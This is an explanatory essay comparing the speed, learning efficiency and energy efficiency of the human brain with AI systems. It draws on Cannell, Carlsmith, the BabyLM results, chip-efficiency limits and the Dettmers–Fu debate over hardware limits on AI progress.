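Even for conscious tasks, the estimated rate depends on the method. The table gives 39 bits a second for speaking and 13 for listening, although people listen to speech as fast as others speak it. Kamper (2026) warns in *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words* that studies define the rate differently and use different data, so their results are not directly comparable. He used language models to measure how predictable English audiobooks are. The more accurately a model predicts the next unit of speech, the fewer bits it takes to encode the recording. Encoding took 28 bits a second with a small model trained on whole words, and 25 with a much larger model that worked from the written text.

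Kamper's audiobooks contain about 163 words a minute, close to the 160 that Zheng and Meister assume for their figure of 13 bits a second. The estimates therefore differ because Zheng and Meister assume 5 bits a word, while Kamper's larger model needs about 9. A better model would need fewer, so his result is an upper estimate, and the true rate for this kind of speech may lie between the two. *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, by Angle, describes the bottleneck as less than 50 bits a second, which fits the table better than a single figure of 10. Angle's company makes brain implants and has an interest in a higher figure, but a factor of five makes little difference to a ratio of 100 million.

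It is harder to tell whether thought runs faster than behaviour. Zheng and Meister expect that a direct link between a brain and a computer would still carry only about 10 bits a second. Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist, told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering can get around the limit. Jiang is less certain, because all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, and thinks experiments are needed to find the speed of any inner stream of plans or meanings.

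A more basic problem for comparisons with AI is that bits per second measures how quickly someone makes choices, not how much thinking goes into each one. A chess position might have 30 legal moves, so choosing one conveys about 5 bits. A grandmaster who spends three minutes on the choice produces 0.03 bits a second, about 400 times less than a typist, but that doesn't mean the typist is thinking 400 times faster. A machine with a high bit rate may likewise be making many easy choices.

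### How fast AI systems work

Machines can act faster than people. Zheng and Meister note that when programs play humans in StarCraft tournaments, organisers limit the programs to a rate of actions a person could sustain. Zheng and Meister also expect that roads built for self-driving cars could eventually suit machines that work at thousands of bits a second.

Language models write much faster than people too, though not a million times faster. Commercial models often produce around 100 tokens a second, where a token is a short word or part of a longer one. That is about 75 words a second, compared with 2 for the advanced typist. If each word carries 5 bits, the model writes at 375 bits a second, nearly 40 times the typist's rate.

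Counting sequential steps gives a similar result. A large language model passes each token through roughly 100 layers in sequence, so at 100 tokens a second it completes about 10,000 layers a second. The brain completes about 100 stages a second, at 10 milliseconds each. This suggests that the model has about a hundredfold advantage, though the comparison is rough because a layer is not equivalent to a stage of brain processing. Most of the chip's millionfold advantage in clock rate disappears because each token takes billions of operations and requires the chip to read the model from memory.

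Machines can have a larger speed advantage in learning. Cannell assumes that a professional Go player trains for about ten years. A machine learning the same way but a million times faster would need about five minutes. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, took around 30 hours, which is about 3,000 times faster than the professional. Such programs often train on many chips at once, so this figure doesn't measure the speed of a single processor. Cannell attributes part of the shortfall from a million to the program learning less than a person from each position it considers.

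Writing quickly also doesn't guarantee reaching a correct result quickly, because many recent models write out long working before they answer. A model that writes 100 tokens a second needs five minutes for a problem that takes 30,000 tokens of working. Someone who solves the same problem in 20 minutes is only four times slower, even though the model writes nearly 40 times faster than a person types.

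Mistakes reduce the advantage further. Suppose each attempt takes time t to write and time c to check, and succeeds with probability p. If the attempts are independent, the average time to a correct result is

(t + c)/p.

If each attempt takes five minutes to write and a person needs ten minutes to check it, and half of the attempts succeed, a success takes 30 minutes on average. If a program can do the checking in one minute, as it often can for computer code with good tests, the average falls to 12 minutes. Running several attempts at once can save more time, unless checking them becomes the new bottleneck. But if a model makes the same mistake on every attempt, its success rate is zero and extra speed doesn't help.

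Some work also depends on processes that computers cannot speed up. If waiting for cells to grow takes up a tenth of a research project's time, an AI that did everything else instantly would finish the project only ten times faster.

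## Does the brain learn and reason as well as its hardware allows?

A machine can use very little energy per operation and still waste most of its operations. A program that alphabetizes a million names by comparing every name with every other makes about 500 billion comparisons. One that sorts short lists and repeatedly merges them into longer ones makes about 20 million. The first method uses about 25,000 times as much energy on any chip, however efficient.

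The energy efficiency of a thinking system is therefore a product:

tasks per joule = operations per joule × tasks per operation.

Studies of ions, spikes and wires concern only the number of operations per joule. Algorithmic efficiency, the number of tasks per operation, needs separate evidence. Yudkowsky expects the brain's software to be less than 1 percent as efficient as the theoretical maximum, in a passage that Cannell disputes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. Cannell thinks the brain's circuits for perception and learning are close to the best possible.

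### Sparse coding in early vision

Cannell's best evidence comes from the first stages of vision. Neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so a list of every point's brightness contains a lot of repetition. Real scenes are also a tiny fraction of all possible images, most of which would look like static. A visual system can use both facts to describe what it sees more compactly. The retina begins this compression with cells that respond mainly to the difference between a small spot and its surroundings.

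Sparse coding is a theory of what the cortex does next. It treats each small patch of an image as a sum of features from a large stock, and looks for the stock that can reproduce any natural patch with only a few features at a time. In a common version, a learning program chooses features φᵢ and activity levels aᵢ that minimise

(patch − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ |aᵢ|.

The squared error keeps the description accurate, while the penalty on activity, with a weight of λ, keeps most features silent.

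In 1996, Olshausen and Field applied this idea to natural images in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*. Their program learned a set of features from the images alone. The features were short bars and edges, each with its own position, angle and width, and they looked like the patterns that excite simple cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex.

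Sparse coding also predicts how V1 cells change when an animal grows up with abnormal vision. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, applied three versions of the theory to six abnormal rearing conditions. All three closely matched the changes experimenters had already found. This is good evidence for the general idea, but the three versions did about equally well, so it doesn't settle exactly what V1 optimises.

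The match with real cells is also imperfect. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* notes that an earlier study found important differences between macaque cells and the features learned by a closely related method. Many cells near the surface of macaque V1 respond to complex patterns instead of simple edges, according to *Complexity and diversity in sparse code priors improve receptive field characterization*, although sparse coding also produces more varied features when it has enough of them. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* notes that researchers have reported both sparse and dense activity in the cortex, and that there is no obvious standard for how sparse it should be.

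Even a perfect match would show only that V1 describes images well. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* cautions that "efficiency" in this field means avoiding redundant information, which is different from saving energy. A system can also describe its input compactly without understanding it or reasoning well about it.

Cannell also draws on evidence from artificial neural networks. In *Brain Efficiency* he says that networks trained on natural images typically learn V1-like features in their first layers, and that when a network doesn't, it is often a sign of a mistake. Evolution and engineers have therefore arrived at similar solutions, as we would expect if those solutions were close to the best.

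This argument works fairly well for edge detection, because both kinds of learner learn from similar images. It is weaker for language and reasoning, because language models learn from human writing. Cannell himself argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that training on the internet partly copies human minds, which is why the models share human quirks such as trouble multiplying numbers. If the resemblance comes from copying, it isn't independent evidence that human reasoning is well designed.

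### Learning from ten billion moments

Cannell also argues that no machine of the brain's size could learn much more than the brain does from a lifetime of about ten billion glances and words.

On some tasks, machines and people need similar amounts of data. By his estimates, AlphaZero matched human champions at Go after about 40,000 games, as many as a professional plays in ten years. ImageNet is a collection of about a million labelled photographs. By 2021, networks that had first learned from unlabelled images could classify ImageNet photographs as well as trained people could, after seeing about 100 labelled examples of each category. A person would need about 40 hours to look through those examples once, and the networks went through them several times.

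Cannell also has a theoretical argument. A language model's error L falls as the amount of training data D grows, roughly according to

L = E + B/D^β,

where E is the error that no amount of data can remove, and B and β are constants. He argues that an ideal learner would follow a power law of this kind, that deep learning already does, and that the brain therefore does too. But learners that follow the same kind of law can still differ a great deal. If β is 0.3, a learner with half the B reaches the same error with a tenth of the data.

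Children may not follow this law. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) analysed parents' repeated reports of which words 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months could say. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to age raised to the power κ. If children only accumulated experience at a steady rate, κ would be 1, and a child 10 percent older would have 10 percent higher odds. Frank estimates that κ is between 10.6 and 13.3. Even at 10.6, a child 10 percent older has 2.7 times the odds.

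He also trained small language models on 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard, and the models' κ stayed around 1. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a preschooler who hears "ibex" a few times at the zoo may repeat it the next day. Frank suggests that older children have faster and better memories and use the language they already know to work out new words. The reports also reflect children's growing ability to speak, so κ may overstate how much faster they learn. Still, if one brain can become so much better at learning within two years, its efficiency at any one age is a poor guide to how efficient a learner could be.

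### A child's words and a model's tokens

People's clearest advantage in sample efficiency is in language. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) estimates that a child is exposed to fewer than 100 million words by age 13. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) extrapolates from the same recordings but gets a higher range of 100 million to 1 billion. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) assumes 30,000 words a day, or about 140 million by age 13.

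DeepSeek (2026) trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens. At 1.3 tokens per word, that is about 25 trillion words, or 250,000 times the number heard by a child who has heard 100 million. Using the highest estimate of a child's exposure, about a billion words, the ratio is still 25,000.

Cannell's own comparison makes the gap look smaller. He estimates that an older person has encountered 10 billion words, which assumes five words a second, day and night, for 64 years. At 30,000 words a day, the total would be about 700 million. Even using the 10 billion figure, he concludes that language models would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as people do to match them.

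The annual BabyLM Challenge tests how much of this gap better methods can close. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) limits training text to 100 million words in the main track and 10 million in a smaller one, and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. One of the main tests checks whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

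Models can do well on this test after training on about as much text as a child encounters in words. In May 2026, the best English score in the new multilingual track was 80.75 percent, from a model trained on about 100 million words (*Right Tool, Right Job*, 2026). *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports almost the same score, 80.5 percent, for Pythia-410m, an ordinary small model trained on about 230 billion words, or 2,300 times as much text. The true difference in the text needed is probably smaller, since Pythia's score may have levelled off long before the end of its training and BabyLM models are usually trained on the same text several times. In the first competition, the best models were already only a few percentage points below people at judging grammar (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, *Bigger is not always better*, 2025).

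Models trained on this little text have more trouble with knowledge and reasoning than with grammar. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) claims the highest score in the 100-million-word track on a test of basic world knowledge, but that score is only 59.5 percent, and guessing would give 50. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that every model in the 2025 competition did worse than people on a set of tasks that includes answering questions about a text and judging what follows from it. The organisers also found that models with so little training couldn't reliably pick up a new task from a few examples in their instructions. The circuits for this seem to develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is far more language than most children hear.

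### Why the comparison is unequal

The count of words leaves out what a child inherits from evolution, which tested learning systems over a very large number of lives. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, while Cannell estimates that the brain's synapses can store 10^15 bits. Genes therefore can't specify what an adult knows, but they can supply a good method of learning and a tendency to attend to faces and voices. Machines also benefit from earlier trial and error, because researchers try many designs before choosing one.

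Children also see, touch and ask questions. At Cannell's figure of 10 bits per word, V4-Pro's training text contains about 2.5 × 10^14 bits, a quarter of the 10^15 bits he thinks a person takes in over a lifetime, mostly through the eyes. But sight can't be the whole explanation, since people born blind also learn to speak fluently.

So far, adding pictures hasn't helped BabyLM models much. No entry trained on both text and images beat the organisers' own models in 2024, and the only one in 2025 didn't either. Charpentier and colleagues think the image data they supplied may be part of the reason. Wilcox and colleagues point out that text also has an advantage over speech, because it is already divided into words, which children have to pick out from a continuous stream of sound.

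The choice of data matters as well. Children hear people talk about things around them, while a large model is trained on whatever its developers collect, including computer code and many versions of the same facts. Cannell expects models could learn from far fewer words if the text were chosen to be informative and connected to sights and actions. Putting easier material first is unlikely to be enough alone. Frank notes that this hasn't improved language models, and that parents don't usually adjust their speech closely to a child's level.

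AI companies also have little reason to train on less text. With the same amount of computing, a developer can train a larger model on less data or a smaller model on more. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that roughly correspond to synaptic strengths, while the brain has about 200 trillion synapses. The brain may learn from less text than AI models partly because it uses a much larger network for each word it hears.

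The brain therefore learns far more language from each word than today's models do. This supports Cannell against the view that the brain learns badly. It doesn't show how close the brain is to the best possible learner, because the models are poor learners themselves.

### Signs of slack in the brain

The first reason to think the brain's algorithms could be much better is the small capacity of working memory, the information a person can hold in mind at once. Psychologists usually put it at about four items, which seems very little for a brain with 200 trillion synapses. But an item can be large, as when a chess master remembers a whole formation of pieces as one item. A small capacity might also keep thinking manageable, since four items form only six pairs to compare, while 20 would form 190. This is a reasonable explanation for why a limit exists, but it doesn't show that four is the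 best limit. People usually write things down when they work on hard problems, which suggests that a larger working memory would help them.

It is harder to argue that the brain does arithmetic as well as its hardware allows. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers by hand takes 64 one-digit multiplications and some additions. If it takes someone three minutes, the brain's synapses handle about 1.8 × 10^16 spikes in that time by Cannell's figures, or nearly 300 trillion for each one-digit multiplication. Much of the brain is busy with other things, such as seeing the paper, but even a millionth of those spikes would be far more than the calculation requires. Cannell concedes the point about multiplication but replies that he is asking how well the brain does what it evolved to do. His claim about vision therefore stands, but mathematics and science are also recent, and there is no particular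 reason to expect the brain to be better suited to them than to long multiplication.

People also make systematic errors in reasoning. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also gives a false alarm for 5 percent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people tested, there will be about one true positive and 50 false ones, so someone who tests positive has only about a 2 percent chance of having the disease. Many people conclude instead that the person probably has it. The calculation is short, so a lack of computing power can't explain the error.

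Some biases may nevertheless be a good use of limited resources. This idea is called resource rationality. On this view, a good thinker doesn't look for the most accurate answer, but for the method with the greatest value after subtracting the cost of the thinking:

net value = expected benefit of the answer − cost of reaching it.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a first guess, is an example. Suppose a first guess is 100 units too low, each round of thought halves the error, and a round is worth the effort only if it removes more than 5 units of error. The first four rounds reduce the error to 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25. A fifth would remove only about 3 more, so it isn't worth the effort. A thinker who stops at the right time will therefore still guess too low every time.

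This explanation is convincing for quick everyday judgements, where speed matters and small errors are harmless. It is less convincing for a doctor who has pen and paper and plenty of time to interpret a positive test. It also takes as given the time and effort that each step of thought requires. If a better brain could do each step with a tenth of the time and effort, the best strategy would leave a much smaller error, so people can make excellent use of their brains even if much better brains are possible. The theory may also explain too much, since almost any mistake looks rational if one assumes that avoiding it would have taken enough time and effort.

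Yudkowsky expects the brain's software to be poor mainly because general intelligence is new, so evolution has had far less time to improve abstract thought than to improve neurons. Cannell replies in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that mammals share one general learning system much older than humans. He rejects the view that the brain is a collection of special-purpose mechanisms with a recently added core of general intelligence. In his account, a brain three times larger and a childhood three times longer, plus some tuning, gave humans about ten times as much training as other primates, which was enough for language.

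If Cannell is right, the learning system has had plenty of time to improve, but the methods people learn with it are still new. Written algebra and controlled experiments are at most a few thousand years old, and *Brain Efficiency* says the mind's software is "still rapidly evolving" through culture. Software that is still improving quickly is unlikely to be near its limit. Cannell also attributes human intelligence to the amount of training, which gives no reason for the benefits of more training to stop at the human amount.

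Differences between people are further evidence of slack. A gifted mathematician's brain runs on about 20 watts, like everyone else's, yet can solve problems that most people never could. Cannell mentions John von Neumann, who was famous for his mental arithmetic, as a possible exception to the brain's inefficiency at multiplication. If von Neumann's brain could multiply efficiently on ordinary power, then other people aren't slow for lack of energy. Children also differ widely. In Frank's five groups of children, κ had a standard deviation between 3.2 and 6.6, although he warns that the estimates for individual children are unreliable.

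A defender of the brain's efficiency can answer that mathematics is a tiny part of what brains do. Two people who differ enormously at proving theorems may be about equally good at recognising faces, following conversations and crossing a road, so their efficiency over all tasks may be similar. Training also explains some of the difference, but if it can make a brain so much better at mathematics for the same power, the brain's earlier methods were wasteful. The differences suggest that most people's brains could do abstract work considerably more efficiently, but they are weaker evidence that the very best brains could.

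### Improvements in AI software

AI software has certainly been less efficient than its hardware allowed, because developers keep finding ways to do the same work with less computation and memory. DeepSeek estimates that when processing a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the operations per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed, and 10 percent of the memory for storing earlier text. It estimates that the smaller V4-Flash needs 10 percent of the operations and 7 percent of the memory, and says the basic version of V4-Flash beats V3.2's on most tests. The savings are especially large for very long texts.

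Progress in learning from less data is more uneven. AlphaZero needed about a tenth as many games as AlphaGo. In the 10-million-word track of the 2025 BabyLM competition, the best new model scored 42.3 overall, while the organisers' best baseline scored 37.4. The baselines included the previous year's winning method. In the 100-million-word track, the best new model scored 39.0, below the best baseline's 43.5. Charpentier and colleagues found that the most effective entries changed the network's design or its training goal. More computing didn't reliably improve scores in either track.

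None of this shows that the brain has room for improvement. An engineer who halves an engine's fuel consumption shows that the old engine was inefficient, but learns nothing about the efficiency of a horse. To show that the brain could be more efficient, we would need a machine that reaches the same skill as a person with fewer operations or less experience. Pocket calculators do this for arithmetic. For most other skills the comparison is too uncertain, because nobody knows how many operations the brain uses.

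Cannell estimates that a brain performs between 10^23 and 10^25 operations in its first 30 years. Training a language model takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters at a time, so training it on 33 trillion tokens took about 10^25 operations, the top of Cannell's range. The model stores far more facts than any 30-year-old and writes competent code, but it was trained on far more text than a person encounters, and people still learn new words and tasks from fewer examples. If a later model could match a skilled adult in every area after 10^22 operations of training, that would be strong evidence that the brain learns inefficiently.

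## Does an efficiency limit cap capability?

Even if the brain is as efficient as Cannell believes, a machine could outperform it by using more energy, more hardware or more time. Anyone who argues that AI is limited because brains are efficient must therefore explain why extra resources would not help. The debate over Cannell's work produced some possible reasons, but each involves a limit on something other than what a machine can do.

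### Birds, aircraft and factories

A reader called Vaniver put the objection to Cannell by comparing birds with aircraft. According to a commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Vaniver said that birds may fly further per calorie, but jets have a higher top speed and carry more passengers. Vaniver's point was that efficiency is a fraction, and that someone travelling from New York to London cares about hours, not calories. Aircraft can also burn more fuel because petroleum is much easier to obtain in bulk than bird food.

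Electricity is also cheap. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a brain's 20 watts would cost about $17.50 a year. An animal whose brain needed a thousand times as much power would starve, but a machine that needed that much to do the same work would use $2 of electricity an hour, far less than a skilled worker earns.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that even if Cannell is right, a superintelligence could "just make a brain the size of a factory". He claimed that 10 to 30 orders of magnitude of improvement were available without making hardware any denser. The upper end of that range is too high, because even the sun's entire output is only 25 orders of magnitude more power than a brain uses. Humanity's total energy use is about 12 orders of magnitude more. But Habryka's argument requires only a gigawatt power station, which supplies enough power for 50 million brains, or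 less than eight orders of magnitude more than one brain uses.

Cannell's answers concern cost, the supply of chips and the pace of takeoff. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told him that $2,000 a year for the electricity to run one artificial worker "is nothing". Cannell replied that renting the hardware would cost about $20,000 a year. At that price, he thought, AI would have little or no advantage over low-paid manual labour, and perhaps a tenfold advantage over programmers and researchers. Demand would then raise GPU prices until factories could make more. These are good reasons to expect AI to replace workers gradually, but they don't show that its ability is limited. A company might pay a million dollars a year for a machine that could solve problems its best researchers can't.

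Cannell calculated in 2023 that a gigawatt could run a data centre with roughly a million GPUs. He put the cost at over $100 billion and said that Nvidia was making fewer than 100,000 of its best data-centre GPUs a year, so its output would have to grow about tenfold first. The industry has since grown very quickly, and The Information reports that xAI alone has around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in computing, put Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts.

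Three years is still a long time by the standards of the sudden takeoff Cannell was arguing against. He runs a marketplace for GPU time, and he says buying, renting or hacking into more GPUs would be far too slow to give a self-improving AI even ten times as much hardware. He seems to be right about this. Habryka replied that chips and better algorithms are in short supply, and that neither has much to do with energy efficiency.

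### How much computing would match a brain

To say how many brains a data centre is worth, we need an estimate of how much computing it takes to do what a brain does. Joseph Carlsmith investigated this for Open Philanthropy, whose interviews with Riedel, Wolpert and Frank were part of the project. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, measures computing in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. He considers four methods:

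1. Count the spikes that arrive at synapses and multiply by the FLOP needed to imitate the effect of each. By Cannell's figures, the brain handles 10^14 of these events a second. At 10 FLOP each, that makes 10^15 FLOP per second.
2. Find a part of the brain whose job machines can already do, and scale up. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's job takes 10^9 calculations a second, and from this he got 10^14 for the whole brain.
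3. Use the Landauer limit, which gives the upper bound of about 10^22 bit erasures a second that Riedel and Wolpert discussed.
4. Compare how much traffic the connections in brains and computers can carry. AI Impacts used this method to get 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second.

Carlsmith gives most weight to estimates based on counting synaptic events, which he thinks make anything from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible. He considers it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough and puts the chance that a machine would need more than 10^21 at under 10 percent.

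He compares the project to estimating how many bricks a new bridge needs by counting the bricks in the only bridge nearby, an old one. That number is certainly enough, but someone might design a bridge that needs far fewer. He also leaves out memory and assumes that someone has already written the right software, which may be the hardest part, so a machine that reached 10^15 FLOP per second would not automatically think like a person.

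The answer also depends heavily on what the machine has to imitate. Carlsmith cites a 2008 study by Sandberg and Bostrom whose estimates run from 10^15 FLOP per second for a simple model of groups of neurons to 10^43 for tracking individual molecules. His own range is much lower than most of these because he requires only that the machine match the brain's performance on tasks.

If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second on 20 watts, it performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, performs about 10^15 16-bit operations per second at 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10^12 per joule. By this measure, the brain is about 35 times as efficient as the H100. At the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the H100 would be almost three times as efficient as the brain, while at the top the brain would be about 3,500 times as efficient as the H100.

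### How much further chips can improve

Conventional chips are still well short of their own limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient they could become if engineers kept the basic design of today's digital chips, which is called CMOS. They modelled the energy for one operation as

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V².

The first term is for the transistors, where Q is the energy lost when one transistor switches and N is the number that switch. The second is for the wires between them, where C is the capacitance per metre, L is the average wire length and V is the voltage. The model assumes one wire for each transistor that switches.

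Each of these quantities has a range of possible future values. For example, the voltage might fall from about 0.7 volts today to between 0.1 and 0.6. When every quantity is at the middle of its range, transistors and wires use about the same energy. Sampling across the ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule at 4-bit precision. Multiplying 16-bit numbers should take about 16 times as much energy, so the equivalent at that precision is 2.9 × 10^14, or about 207 times the H100's efficiency. The uncertainty is roughly a factor of five in each direction, so anything from 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency is quite possible.

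When Ho and colleagues wrote, the energy efficiency of GPUs had been doubling about every 2.7 years. A 207-fold improvement is a little under eight doublings, so at that pace chips would reach the limit in the early 2040s.

Progress since then has roughly followed this trend. By Nvidia's specifications, the B200, which followed the H100 about two years later, performs 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second at 1,000 watts. That is 1.6 times as many operations per joule as the H100, and about 130 times below the estimated limit. The B200 does 4-bit arithmetic four times as fast as 16-bit, whereas an ideal circuit would do it 16 times as fast, so at 4 bits the chip is more than 500 times below the estimated limit.

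| System | 16-bit operations per joule |
|---|---|
| Brain, low end of Carlsmith's range | 5 × 10^11 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.25 × 10^12 |
| Brain, at 10^15 FLOP per second | 5 × 10^13 |
| Limit for conventional chips (Ho and colleagues) | 2.9 × 10^14 |
| Brain, high end of Carlsmith's range | 5 × 10^15 |

If 10^15 is about right for the brain, the best possible conventional chip would be around six times more efficient. This fits Cannell's claim that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for conventional computers. It also means chips could eventually overtake the brain in efficiency without exotic technology. However, the comparison overstates chips' efficiency because the model counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits and leaves out the energy for fetching data from memory. But the model also excludes reversible and analog computing,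 optical connections, and designs that store data where they compute, any of which might raise the limit.

A more energy-efficient chip would currently save its owner little money. Ho and colleagues give the price of an H100 as $30,000. Running it at full power for five years takes about $3,000 of electricity, so a chip that used no energy would reduce the combined cost of chip and electricity by only 9 percent.

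### The energy in one answer

Google reported in 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, enough to run a 20-watt brain for about 43 seconds. Someone who spent ten minutes writing the same answer would use 3.3 watt-hours in the brain alone, nearly 14 times as much, and about 17 in the whole body.

The two figures are not directly comparable. Google's figure is for a typical prompt, and people often ask for something short and easy. A model that writes pages of working before it answers uses much more energy. Google's figure includes the energy for cooling and idle machines, but not for training the model. The brain's 20 watts also supports sight, balance and everything else the person is doing at the time.

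Including training energy changes the comparison little for a widely used model, because all its users share the same training run. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 10^25 operations to train. On H100s working at a fifth of their top speed, this would use about 10 gigawatt-hours, nearly 2,000 times what a person's brain uses in its first 30 years. Spread over 100 billion prompts, that adds only 0.1 watt-hours to each. People have to learn everything separately, so for work that many people want done, a model can learn much less efficiently than a person and still use less energy overall.

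### A data centre's worth of brains

Colossus 2's 946 megawatts would power 47 million human brains. Cannell estimates that GPUs would need a kilowatt to match one brain, which is roughly what an H100 draws once the rest of its server is included. Colossus 2 could power nearly a million such machines, so even at 50 times the power use of a brain, they would make up an enormous workforce.

Carlsmith's range makes this figure very uncertain. With one H100 for every kilowatt, the data centre could perform about 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP per second at most. If matching a brain takes 10^17 FLOP per second, that would be enough for 9,500 brains. If it takes more than 10^21, which he thinks unlikely, the data centre could not match even one, and an efficiency gap would keep AI below human level, at least until chips improved or companies built larger data centres.

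A million human-level minds are also not the same as one mind a million times more capable. One commenter pointed out that a factory-sized mind would need a vast amount of training. By the usual rule for language models, the best amount of training data grows in proportion to model size, so a model 10,000 times larger needs 10,000 times as much data and 100 million times as much compute. If a human-level model took 10^28 FLOP, the larger one would take 10^36. Colossus 2, running H100s at top speed, could train the smaller model in four months but would need over 30 million years to train the larger one.

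This is a serious difficulty for anyone who expects to build a superintelligence just by making today's networks vastly bigger. But it depends on current training methods, and a developer could use the data centre's power in other ways, such as running many copies of a network that divide up a problem and check one another's work, or letting each copy work on it for much longer.

Cannell's energy argument is more convincing for the world as a whole. He says the world's power supply could not run enough GPUs to give artificial minds much more total computing power than the human population has. The world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average. That would run 3.5 billion minds at a kilowatt each, fewer than half the number of people alive, or 175 billion at 20 watts each. So efficiency would matter a great deal for running more artificial minds than there are people, but much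 less for building one machine better than any scientist.

### Dettmers's hardware limit and Fu's reply

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks hardware will stop AI much earlier. His *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) argues that people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) neglect the physical side of computing. Seampoint's *We've Crossed the AGI Humility Threshold* summarises a central point: transistors keep getting smaller and cheaper, but moving data to them does not get cheaper. Dettmers also argued in a podcast debate, *The End of GPU Scaling?*, that returns are diminishing and that GPUs will no longer improve meaningfully.

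Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. AI progress requires more and more computing.
2. Computing depends on moving data, which is improving much more slowly than arithmetic.
3. GPUs have no large improvements left.
4. Therefore progress will stop before AGI.

The second step is well supported. According to figures from Ho and colleagues, fetching a 16-bit number from a separate memory chip takes about 500 times as much energy as using it once.

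Dettmers also knows the third step's subject well. He developed widely used methods for running models at low precision, one of the main ways to get more from a chip, and he writes on his site that he left this research in 2024 partly because it was reaching diminishing returns. But the estimate by Ho and colleagues suggests that GPUs could still become much more energy efficient. Even if data movement prevents most of that gain, "no large improvements" is a strong claim. A reader of Dettmers's essay also objected that it ignores analog hardware such as memristors, components that can store a number and compute with it in the same place.

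Dan Fu, who leads Together AI's low-level GPU software team, replied a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argues that developers waste most of the capacity of the hardware they already have. Leading training runs often use only about 20 percent of the chips' peak arithmetic capacity, and models answering users often use less than 10 percent. He adds that current models don't yet show what the newest hardware can do, because developers trained them on older hardware and the largest new clusters have yet to affect results. The Information's report supports his claim about waste, citing an internal memo that put xAI's figure at around 11 percent.

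It is less clear how much of this developers could recover. Training would run five times faster if it went from 20 percent to a perfect 100, but 50 percent is a more realistic hope. The low figures for answering users are partly a result of the problem Dettmers describes. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* explains that memory usually limits how fast a model writes text, so the arithmetic circuits sit idle waiting for data. Each second, an H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes from its memory and perform about 10^15 operations. With 16-bit numbers, it has to use each number it reads for about 300 users at once to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. Better software can group users together, but it can't make the memory faster.

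The weakest part of Dettmers's argument is the step from limits on hardware to limits on progress, as his own work shows. In late 2024 he raised a small model's score on a test of fixing software bugs without changing the model or the chips. At first it solved almost none of the problems. It often miscopied the names of functions, so he wrote a program to match its misspellings to the real names, which raised the score to 7 percent. Making sure that its commands were properly closed raised it to 14 percent, and further changes raised it to 24, close to the 25 percent that OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o achieved at the time.

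Dettmers thinks AI is useful. In January 2026 he wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90 percent of code and text, and that a model had written over 95 percent of his December essay from ideas he dictated. AI models have improved since the December essay, but ten months is too short to test a forecast about where hardware will end up. For now, he makes a good case that progress from better chips will get harder and more expensive. He doesn't show that AI progress will stop, because developers can also buy more chips and improve their software.

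### What a limit on efficiency would constrain

An efficiency limit would set a minimum cost for AI. Ho and colleagues point out that if chips became very cheap but stopped becoming more energy-efficient, the cost of electricity would determine how much computing a given budget could buy. Training runs beyond some size would then be unaffordable, and a task that needed a trillion times more computing might never become feasible.

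An efficiency limit would also restrict how many copies of an AI could run at once. Dettmers writes that even agents able to do any task could not do every task at once, because GPUs are finite, so people would still have to decide which work mattered most.

An efficiency limit would constrain robots sooner than data centres. A 2-kilowatt-hour battery would run a 700-watt chip for less than three hours, even if the robot used no power to move, but it would run a 20-watt brain for 100 hours. Cannell expects people to remain useful as "highly efficient general purpose robots" long after AI has taken most of the better-paid intellectual jobs. A robot can partly avoid the limit by sending its harder problems to a data centre, if it has a reliable connection and can wait for the answer.

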